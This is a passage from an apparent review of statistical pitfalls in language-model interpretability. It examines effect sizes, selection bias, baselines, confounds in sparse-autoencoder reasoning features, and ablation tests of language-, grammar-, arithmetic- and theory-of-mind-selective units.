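Another way to measure the effect of selection or fitting is to repeat the procedure on data with shuffled condition labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this when searching for latents associated with how models answer introspective questions. They shuffled the model's answers between groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activation over all the latents. A candidate's difference then has to exceed the largest differences found in shuffled data, not just a typical one. Their shuffling treats each answer as independent,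 although they sampled 100 answers to each prompt for two of the three models. Shuffling whole prompts would have been a stricter test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead applies false discovery control to SAE latents.

When a direction is fitted to the data, the researcher has to refit it after every shuffle of the labels. Keeping the original direction and only resampling the examples ignores the uncertainty in the fit. *Excess Separability* (2026) compared the two methods in simulations of a trained classifier with no true effect. Resampling with a fixed classifier gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, and refitting to shuffled labels gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

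A random direction shows how much separation exists without fitting, whereas shuffled labels show how much the fitting creates. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for interventions on activations. Random directions can separate conditions that truly differ. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.60 for arbitrary directions in a single layer, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 by the formula for normal distributions. A fitted direction that does no better than this on held-out data is not special, even if the separation is real.

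### An audit of 17 language models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much such choices affect claims that language models resemble brains. They tested claims about directions that steer a model towards a concept, neurons tuned to numbers, neurons specific to one language, and a linear map of the world. The tests covered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their protocol required researchers to select neurons, directions and settings on one part of the data and score them on another. It also required comparisons with control analyses that shuffled the labels or replaced real concepts with pseudo-concepts.

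One part of the audit looked for neurons that respond selectively to a single concept, like the "concept cells" neuroscientists have reported in the human brain. On a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on held-out data. (The paper calls this roughly halving, but it is a fall of two thirds.) For several concepts, the held-out value was below the pseudo-concept baseline.

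Small samples may explain much of the drop. Wu and colleagues built steering directions from about three to eight sentences for each concept and ten neutral sentences. With six concept sentences and ten neutral ones, the largest d among 14,336 independent noise neurons (the number in one layer of Llama-3-8B) would typically be about 2.8. Across 32 such layers, it would be about 3.9. A d of 6 is above both values, but much of it could still be noise.

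A held-out d′ of 2 would still be a strong result if the comparison were otherwise fair, but it is not enough by itself to establish that a neuron represents a concept. If the same search finds an equally selective neuron for a pseudo-concept used as a baseline, the first neuron's selectivity is not evidence that it represents the real concept.

Wu and colleagues also tried fixing a selected neuron at a chosen value, which made the model's output worse without moving it towards the concept. Directions computed from whole activation vectors did steer the output. For example, adding a "Paris" direction to Llama-3.1-8B moved an everyday story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. A direction passed their test if it made words for its concept more likely relative to words for a control concept, the control concept's direction did the opposite, and random directions had no such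 effect. In each of five Qwen3 models, between 71% and 100% of the 24 concepts passed, with the layer and strength chosen on other concepts.

The steering directions came from a handful of sentences, so their in-sample d would be greatly inflated. With six concept sentences, ten neutral ones and a participation ratio of 50, fitting to noise alone would give a d of about 3.7. The directions still changed the model's output on new prompts in the expected way, so a direction can be useful even when its d is inflated and therefore poor evidence for it.

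Other findings in the audit held up on data not used for fitting. On held-out data, the best number-tuned neuron in each model had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number. Linear predictions of the latitude and longitude of held-out cities explained 43% to 68% of the variance in all 17 models, and close to none when the researchers shuffled the labels.

The number neurons also show a form of selection bias that held-out data cannot fix, in which the ranking statistic determines what kind of neuron researchers can find. When the researchers ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell. They then used a criterion that allowed for curves and found that every model had neurons whose activation peaked at an intermediate number.

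### Can inflated values still rank layers?

A researcher may not need an accurate d to choose between layers. Hundia and colleagues, for example, choose a steering layer by d′, which they compute from the same examples that define the direction. If fitting inflates d′ by a similar amount at every layer, the layer with the highest in-sample d′ will still have the largest true separation.

The formula supports this argument when the layers have similar participation ratios and the same number of examples, because 2p/n is then about the same at every layer and in-sample d rises with Δ. The same reasoning applies to comparing behaviours at one layer, provided that the activations for each behaviour vary in about the same number of dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares behaviours in this way, with 250 training examples for each.

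But the participation ratio can change with depth, as it did in Oskin's models. Suppose a middle layer has 10 equally variable dimensions and a true separation of 1, and the last layer has 70 dimensions and a true separation of 0.5. The results depend on the sample size.

| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| True separation | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| In-sample d, 100 examples per condition | 1.10 | 1.28 |
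| Held-out d, 100 examples per condition | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| In-sample d, 300 examples per condition | 1.03 | 0.85 |

The in-sample ranking selects the wrong layer with 100 examples per condition and the right one with 300. If the true separations were 6 and 5 instead, the ranking would be correct with either sample size, because the inflation would be small by comparison. In-sample rankings are therefore least reliable for weak effects, small samples and layers that differ in dimension. Differences in dimension may be common. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that a global measure of dimension rose with depth in the models it studied, which would bias in-sample rankings toward later layers.

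Hundia and colleagues had 300 examples per behaviour in their multiple-choice experiments. For three of the five behaviours, the highest d′ was roughly 5 to 10. With independent groups of that size, noise alone would produce a d′ of 5 only if the participation ratio were 3,750, which is implausible given the values measured elsewhere. For the other two behaviours, survival instinct and sycophancy, the highest d′ was only 1.7 to 2.5, and noise alone could produce 1.7 with a participation ratio of about 430. The examples are matched pairs, which makes inflation even less likely.

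Their results on new prompts fit this division. They checked whether a steered answer's activation fell on the side of the midpoint that matched the behaviour in the answer. The correlation between side and behaviour was 0.92 to 1.00 for the behaviours with a high d′, but only −0.07 to 0.30 for the other two. If a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5 had carried over to new answers, with normal distributions and equal numbers of each kind, the correlation would have been about 0.6 to 0.8. The shortfall may be partly due to inflation, but steering, which changes the mix of answers, and the small test sets of 50 prompts may also contribute.

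Ranking behaviours together also becomes unreliable when their sample sizes differ. *Excess Separability* requires its baseline and its comparison to contain the same number of items, because a classifier's accuracy depends on how many examples it has. Sample size also affects d. With a participation ratio of 100 and no true difference, a behaviour with 50 examples per condition would have an in-sample d of 2, and one with 500 would have a d of 0.63.

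## Does a large effect size show that a feature represents the concept?

If a feature has a large d on held-out data, it separates the two conditions, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This is not enough to show that the feature represents the concept behind the contrast, such as reasoning, though researchers often conclude that it does. Any other difference between the two sets of texts can also produce a large d. Such a difference is a confound if it could explain the result in place of the concept.

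Suppose an SAE latent has a fixed positive value whenever a text contains the word "wait" and is otherwise zero. If the word appears in a share p₁ of the reasoning texts and p₂ of the other texts, then with equal groups

d = (p₁ − p₂) / √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2 )

If a feature is either on or off, and is on in 60% of the documents in one dataset and 20% in the other, d is 0.89. This is typical of the latents that Ma and colleagues selected as candidate reasoning features. If the shares are 99% and 1%, d is 9.8. A formatting mark could easily produce shares like these if one dataset adds it to nearly every document. Few concepts divide two datasets this cleanly, so a very large d can be a reason to suspect a confound.

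*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares SAE latents when a model writes out its reasoning and when it does not. In the first case, the tokens that activate the top 20 latents include many connectives, such as "therefore" and "implies". The paper interprets one latent as a proxy for exploratory reasoning and self-correction. But the latent might only detect the words people use when they explore and correct themselves, and the comparison alone cannot rule this out.

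### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in written reasoning.
- It responds in much the same way when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

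A large d is evidence only for the first. To test the second, they took the 100 latents with the largest d in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

They then ran the token-insertion test described earlier on 500 web texts, using the tokens that activated each latent most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted these tokens in eight ways, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the text or adding short sequences, and kept the largest of the eight values of d. Adding up their results for the 14 combinations gives the following totals.

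| Largest d from inserting tokens | Label | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 614 (44%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 167 (12%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 255 (18%) |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 364 (26%) |

(A latent selected with both reasoning datasets counts twice.) Inserting tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates at least weakly, depending on the combination. The paper gives this range for all 22 of its configurations, but it fits only these 14. Including the other eight widens it to 43–96%. The lowest figures come from two older Gemma 2 models, where most of the affected latents were only weakly token-driven.

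Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the 364 context-dependent candidates. Gemini received examples of what activated a latent, proposed an explanation and wrote two kinds of text to test it. The first kind fitted the explanation but contained no reasoning. Such a text was a counterexample if the latent's value exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts. The second kind paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent, and was a counterexample if the value stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

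None of the 248 candidates met the criteria. One latent was active on worked division problems written in the first person, with phrases such as "I need to figure out". It was also strongly active on first-person instructions for setting an alarm clock but inactive on an impersonal solution to one of the same division problems, so a style of narration better explained its activity.

The top latents also changed with the reasoning dataset. For the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same for a dataset of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields. Latents that tracked reasoning in general should have ranked highly with both, though some difference is unsurprising because the questions differ so much.

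### Why sparsity could favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might learn cues more readily than reasoning. They model the activation vector for a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, so each component of bg has a typical size of b/√(k − 1).

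In the model, the SAE already has a latent for every one of these directions, and it chooses the latent values z₁, …, zₖ to minimise

squared reconstruction error + λ (|z₁| + … + |zₖ|)

Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution moves each component towards zero by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and g has 100 components. The penalty shrinks the cue's value from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. The components of g have a typical size of 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most become zero and only about 1.2% of g's squared length remains. If g had four components instead of 100, about half would remain. The penalty therefore removes much more of the information when it is spread thinly over many directions than when it is concentrated in one.

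This result assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If reasoning itself had a consistent direction, that direction would survive for the same reason the cue does. The components of g also average to zero, so a comparison of average projections would miss them even without a sparsity penalty. The model shows how an SAE could learn cue detectors, but experiments have to determine whether language models represent reasoning the way g describes. Ma and colleagues likewise present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

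### How strong is the evidence against reasoning features?

The insertion test deliberately looks for the strongest response by taking the largest of eight values of d. With 500 texts in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so noise would push the largest of the eight above 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues compare altered texts only with unaltered ones. Putting three stray tokens at the start of a text also makes the text odd, and this method was the most effective for about 70% of latents in the one configuration where they compared methods. Inserting random words would have shown how much of the response was due to the oddity.

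The labels can also make a partial explanation look complete. A latent counts as weakly token-driven if its d is 0.9 between reasoning and web text and 0.3 after token insertion, even though the tokens may account for only part of its response to reasoning. In one configuration, the mean activation across latents was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap. But the median was 26 on web text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning text. The mean reflects a few latents with very high values, and the inserted tokens probably explain much less for many of the others.

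The later test is even stricter, because Cohen's d describes average behaviour on natural text, while Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind to find a few failures. A latent could indicate reasoning well on ordinary text and still fail. The paper includes no positive control, such as a latent for a simpler, well-understood concept, so it is hard to know how often a good feature would pass.

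Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom, and many people would call that reasoning. In another, the original text considers where ethical problems might arise in AI development, while the paraphrase states that they are most prominent in data collection. A latent that stopped responding to the paraphrase because the deliberation was gone would be behaving correctly.

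Each text in the study was only 64 tokens long, which may be too short for a latent that tracks a long argument. Ma and colleagues also point out that they tested latents one at a time. Their results do not rule out that a model represents reasoning across many latents, or that a latent responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning. The study does show that a d of around 1 on this kind of contrast is weak evidence for a dedicated reasoning latent, since so many latents with such values respond to much simpler properties.

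### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A confound can be so easy to detect that even an untrained network separates the conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. When they didn't correct for multiple comparisons, their analysis showed "brain activity" related to the emotions in the pictures. The paper looks for similar false findings in language models by repeating analyses on networks with random weights.

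One of their experiments used BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the activations over a sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat chance at every layer, with large effect sizes. But they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

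Random networks can do this because the same word always starts with the same vector, even if that vector is random. The average over a sentence therefore depends on which words it contains, and random layers do not completely scramble this information. A probe can learn that the vectors for "terrible" and "boring" indicate a negative review. Sentiment is easy to predict from words, so high accuracy does not show that BERT has learned to represent it.

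The result is also compatible with BERT having learned something about sentiment. The test computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained one. A real but modest advantage for the trained network could fail this test, and its advantage did tend to increase in later layers.

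The other two experiments found differences. BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks at identifying each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The effect sizes were much smaller than when BERT was compared with always guessing the most common answer, because many words have a usual part of speech that a probe can learn from the word alone.

For geography, the researchers used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations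 of the random results. That figure is large partly because the results varied little between random networks, so it is much better evidence that the improvement is real than that it is large.

The geography results also bear on the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, which used shuffled labels as the baseline for predicting city locations. Beating that baseline shows that the activations contain information about location, but not whether the information was already in the vectors for the place names. Different baselines therefore support different conclusions:

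| Baseline | What a better result is evidence for |
|---|---|
| Guessing or shuffled labels | The activations contain information about the condition |
| A network with all weights random | Training made the information easier to read |
| Trained token vectors with random layers | The later layers add to what the token vectors contain |
| A random rotation of the activations | Individual neurons match the concept better than arbitrary directions do |
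| An SAE with random directions | Training the SAE found better directions |

For the last baseline, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). A clear explanation for a latent, or strong separation between examples with and without the concept, is therefore poor evidence that training the SAE uncovered a component the model uses.

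In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description helped that model identify where the latent was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. But in random networks, each latent tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the responses spread over more tokens in later layers.

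That difference is a reason to measure abstractness directly. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) proposes a measure and compares it with a score for how strongly a latent responds to words associated with reasoning. Across 98 latents, the rank correlation between the two was −0.21, so latents that responded more strongly to these words were, if anything, slightly less abstract by this measure.

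A feature that outperforms features from a random network may still detect only a cue, such as the word "wait", because a trained network may have learned to detect that word very accurately. To rule that out, researchers have to change the texts.

### Separating the concept from its cues

The simplest way to do so is to vary the concept and the cue independently. For backtracking, the step in reasoning where someone abandons one approach and tries another, this gives four kinds of text:

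| | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | Wait, the bridge is closed. Take the ferry. | Wait here until the ferry leaves. |
| Without "wait" | The bridge is closed, so take the ferry instead. | The ferry leaves at noon. |

An ordinary contrast between reasoning and web text mostly compares the top left cell with the bottom right. A latent for the word "wait" and a latent for backtracking would both separate those cells. The other two cells distinguish the latents, because the word latent responds to "Wait here until the ferry leaves" and the backtracking latent responds to the sentence about taking the ferry instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also concludes that researchers need to vary verbal cues independently of the reasoning operation.

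Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Beyond Token Scale*. They compared ordinary SAEs, trained on individual tokens, with SAEs trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In each SAE they looked for latents that detected backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning, and fixed the latents and their thresholds before testing. They then rewrote passages to remove either the verbal cues or the reasoning while keeping the other.

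On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs detected the most reasoning overall. Without the cue words, both token-level SAEs detected less than 5% of the backtracking passages, while the best passage-level SAE still detected 66%. So the method that did best on the original passages depended heavily on cue words, at least for backtracking.

These results also affect how to interpret the study by Ma and colleagues. If a latent can detect backtracking without the usual words, the model's activations must contain information about backtracking beyond those words. Some of the failures may then be due to how researchers train SAEs. However, the passage-level latent missed a third of the cases, and a rewritten passage can contain cues that its writers did not notice.

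Matched texts can also reveal what a large d does not show. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 241 sets of short texts that mostly expressed the same thing in different forms. One set contained "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author ran the texts through two models, GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B, and picked the five SAE latents most selective for each topic and each form.

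The mean d of these "specialist" latents was 5.11 in GPT-2 and 7.22 in Gemma. If they represented topics such as arithmetic, the same latents should have been specialists for every form of a topic. But the average overlap between two forms was only 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, where 1 means the two sets of specialists are identical and 0 means they share none. With five latents per form, sharing one gives an overlap of 0.11. About a third of the pairs of forms shared none.

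The large d values and the low overlap are compatible because of how the author defined the contrast. For a latent for arithmetic in symbols, the author compared its activations on that arithmetic with its activations on texts about other topics, such as Python code and French phrases. The author left out arithmetic in words to avoid penalising a latent for responding to related texts. A latent for digits and a latent for arithmetic could therefore both have a very large d, and only the comparison between forms could distinguish them.

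The author also found signs of meaning outside the specialists. Across all the latents together, texts on the same topic were more similar than texts on different topics, even when their form differed. In GPT-2, the average similarity was about 0.50 within topics and 0.14 between them. This is consistent with information about a concept being spread over many latents while the most selective ones respond to form. But "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight" share words as well as a topic, so vocabulary could explain part of the similarity.

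No set of pairs removes every confound, because the two texts in a pair must differ in some way. If every positive example contains "not" and every negative example lacks it, researchers cannot tell from the pairs whether a feature represents negation or the word. They can reduce this problem by varying how the pairs express the concept, so that no single word or format always appears with it.

### Specificity and sensitivity

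A feature can fail to represent a concept in two ways. It may lack specificity, meaning it also activates when the concept is absent, or lack sensitivity, meaning it fails to activate on some instances of the concept. Ma and colleagues tested specificity with non-reasoning texts and sensitivity with paraphrases.

Cohen's d combines both into one number. For a latent that is either zero or at a fixed value, the formula for the "wait" latent applies, with p₁ as the sensitivity and p₂ as the rate of false positives. These three invented latents have the same d:

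| Latent | Active when the concept is present | Active when it is absent | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% | 0.82 |
| B | 100% | 75% | 0.82 |
| C | 69% | 31% | 0.82 |

The concept is always present when latent A is active, but A's inactivity is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Latent B is active whenever the concept is present, but its activation is weak evidence because it can also be active when the concept is absent. Latent C is only moderately informative in either state. A researcher who wants clear examples of a concept would prefer A, while one who must not miss any examples would prefer B.

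Measured specificity also depends on which texts the researcher checks. A latent that does not activate on any of 1,000 web pages might still activate on first-person instructions for assembling furniture, and the check would miss this if none of the pages contained such instructions. The most informative negative examples lack the concept but share its usual vocabulary and style.

Researchers often judge a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which can show what the latent responds to but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to measure these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

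Of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in a large SAE, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so its measured sensitivity is a rough estimate. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would respond to five or fewer about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82 low results, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 23 lowest.

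Alternatively, the new texts may have been poor examples. To check this, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with original texts that had activated it. They judged 79% of the failures to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate when a more specific one does. For example, a latent for mathematics might respond to geometry and arithmetic but not to algebra, because another latent activates on algebra instead. The mathematics latent would still have a large d in a contrast with few algebra texts, so the effect size would not reveal the gap.

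The true sensitivity of SAE latents may be lower than these averages. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs, and the remaining ones are probably simpler than average.

Their method also measures sensitivity to texts like those that activate the latent, and these texts may not match the concept a researcher has in mind. A latent that detects the word "wait" could get a perfect score, since the new texts would contain "wait" too. Measuring its sensitivity to backtracking requires examples of backtracking collected without looking at what activates the latent.

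## Does a large effect size show that the model uses the feature?

Cohen's d cannot show what the rest of the network does with a feature, even one that represents the concept perfectly. Suppose a researcher computes d for every feature at layer 10 of a model, then randomizes the weights in all later layers. The model would now produce gibberish, but every d at layer 10 would stay the same.

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. They can ablate it, which means removing its contribution, usually by setting it to zero, or they can steer the model by increasing the feature's activation or adding a whole direction to the residual stream. The results sometimes agree with effect sizes, but not always.

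### Why separation and use can come apart

Many experiments measure a model's logit difference, the gap between the scores (logits) it gives to two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No". For small changes, a feature's effect on this gap is roughly proportional to how far the feature moves:

change in logit difference ≈ g × (m₁ − m₂) = g × d × sₚ

Here g is the change in the logit difference for each unit of change in the feature, and it depends on the weights between the feature and the output. Cohen's d is only one of the three factors on the right, so features with the same d can affect the output very differently, as in these invented examples:

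| | Raw shift | Standard deviation | d | g | Change in logit difference | Odds of one answer over the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | × 1.02 |
| Feature B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | × 55 |
| Feature C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |

If the three features' values are normally distributed, a monitor could use any one of them to tell the conditions apart with 84% accuracy. But only feature B has much effect on the answer. Feature C has none, perhaps because the network computes it for some other purpose.

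Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step, but this does not equalize the scales of A and B, because it divides by the size of the whole vector rather than by each feature's own standard deviation. Feature A would have the same effect as B only if its g were 200, and we could not tell this from the activations at that layer.

A feature that affects the output can also seem unimportant in an ablation because another feature duplicates it. Suppose a later neuron activates whenever the sum of two features exceeds 1, and each of them equals 2 when the concept is present. Setting either to zero leaves a sum of 2, so the neuron still activates. Only ablating both would show that the model depends on them.

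Ablation can also make a unit seem relevant to the contrast when it isn't. If a unit stays close to 100 in both conditions, its d is about zero, but zeroing it moves it by 100, far outside its normal range. That may wreck the output for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Some researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces a feature with its average value. Most also ablate random units for comparison, although these may have much smaller activations than the selected ones.

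### Units that respond to language

The experiments of AlKhamissi and colleagues give the clearest example of models using the units that best separate two kinds of input. They ranked units in 18 models by Welch's t for sentences against strings of non-words, then ablated the top-ranked units in ten of the models. They tested these ten models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, which covers a broader set of language tasks. Without ablation, the average score over the ten models and three benchmarks was 73.3. The table gives the averages after ablation.

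| Share of units ablated | Most language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

These averages understate the damage, because a model can get many answers right by guessing. On BLiMP, where it chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, guessing gives 50%. Ablating the top 1% of units lowered the average BLiMP score from 82.7 to 58.7, and four of the ten models ended within four points of 50.

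The number of units that had to be ablated to cause a large drop in score varied by model. Ablating 46 units in Gemma-2B reduced the average score from 69.7 to 45.4, while ablating 163 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced it by less than two points.

The t-test found units that clearly matter to the model, but it is less clear that they are specific to language. With the top 1% of them ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", whereas with random units ablated it completed the sentence correctly. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, and so cannot perform any task presented in words. A unit that the model needs for processing any ordinary text would pass the same ablation test, so the comparison with random units doesn't show what the units do.

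### Narrower contrasts

Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied the method to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they used 500 sentence pairs to choose the top 1% of units. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other 500 pairs, so selection on the test data cannot explain the result. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Ablating the top units also did more damage than ablating random ones when they used mean ablation, and when they chose 0.5% or 5% of units.

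The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but averaged only 3.9 in the other five, and in DeepSeek it was 0.8. Yet the selected units were highly consistent from one half of the data to the other, and phenomena with more consistent units did not show significantly larger ablation effects. So a researcher can be confident that certain units respond to a grammatical error and still not know whether the model relies on them to recognise it.

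AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two narrower contrasts. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared hard sums with easy ones, then tested the ablated models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, they compared ten stories in which a character holds an outdated belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign shows an outdated scene. They then tested the models on ToMi, which asks where people think an object is. The table gives the average drops for all four contrasts, though the sets of models differ.

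| Contrast | Examples per condition | Drop after ablating the top 1% | Drop after ablating a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words | 240 | 28.5 | 2.4 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 500 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Hard and easy sums | 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| False beliefs and false photographs | 10 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The units selected for theory of mind were no more important on average than random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with evidence of specialised units in three models for mathematics and four for theory of mind. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, ablating the theory-of-mind units reduced the ToMi score from 72.5 to 63.0, while ablating random units reduced it only to 69.0, which does look like specialisation. But in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating the selected units reduced the score from 70.6 to 66.8, while ablating random units reduced it to 53.5.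 Since differences this large occur in both directions, some of the apparent specialisation may be due to chance.

Phi-3.5 also shows why the random comparison is necessary. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated its theory-of-mind units, its accuracy on questions about false beliefs fell from 51% to 18%. Ablating random units produced the same fall, and in both cases accuracy on questions about true beliefs rose to at least 97%. The ablations had apparently made the model give one kind of answer more often, so the fall does not show that it had lost its ability to track beliefs.

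### A larger test with a negative result

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these two contrasts on a larger scale, in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1% of units in each model to zero and compared the result with doing the same to the bottom 1% and to 15 random sets. They used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics.

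Ablating the top units was not significantly worse than ablating the bottom or random ones on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more damage than ablating the top or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the mathematics units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the units chosen for theory of mind.

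The result for the bottom units may be less strange than it sounds. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation, but entries of the residual stream can be negative, so a unit with a very low value may be far from zero, and setting it to zero is then a large change. If a researcher ranks units by a signed t-statistic, the units at the bottom respond much more to the control condition and may have a very large negative d.

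The non-significant results also don't prove that the top units are unimportant. The tests compared conditions across models, with 11 models for four of the benchmarks and 5 for the other two. To reach p = 0.05 in a paired t-test, the average difference has to be at least 0.67 times the standard deviation of the differences with 11 models, and 1.24 times with 5. The tests could easily have missed a modest but real effect. Low statistical power is a weaker explanation for the finding that the mathematics units mattered more for theory of mind, because it would not by itself produce a consistent difference in the wrong direction.

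### What explains the difference?

With ten stories in each condition, chance has a large influence on which units a researcher selects. Even if no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, the top 1% would have a d above about 1.1. A unit with a true d of 0.5 would pass that cut-off only about 10% of the time. With 240 examples per condition, the cut-off would be about 0.21, and the same unit would nearly always pass it. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across the layers than the language and arithmetic units, and they suggest that the small number of stories may be the reason.

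Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, though. The arithmetic contrast used 100 sums of each kind, enough for a unit with a true d of 0.5 to pass the corresponding cut-off almost nine times in ten. Ablating the arithmetic units still did only slightly more damage than ablating random ones. The grammar contrasts had about twice as many examples as the language contrast but much smaller ablation effects.

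Confounds could explain part of the arithmetic result. The hard sums used numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy ones between 1 and 20. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers would separate these conditions very well but would help little with geometry or probability problems. Jamaa and colleagues also blame narrow contrasts, and suggest adding other operations, logic puzzles and memory tasks.

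The contrasts also differ in how much of the model's processing they involve. Almost everything a language model learns is useful for sentences but not for strings of non-words, so contrasting the two is likely to select units that the model needs all the time. Stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs require nearly the same processing, so the contrast between them may involve only a small part of it. If the arithmetic contrast happened to select more units of general importance, that would also explain why mathematics units could affect theory-of-mind scores.

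A narrow ability may also depend on many units at once. Removing 1% of them would then have little effect, even if the selection were perfect. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the top units can miss representations spread across many units. In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, holding one selective neuron at a fixed value did not move the output towards its concept, but directions that combined many neurons did.

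Scoring could also matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which of the possible answers the model assigned the highest probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had it generate an answer. An ablated model might still assign the right answer the highest probability but fail to generate it in the expected form.

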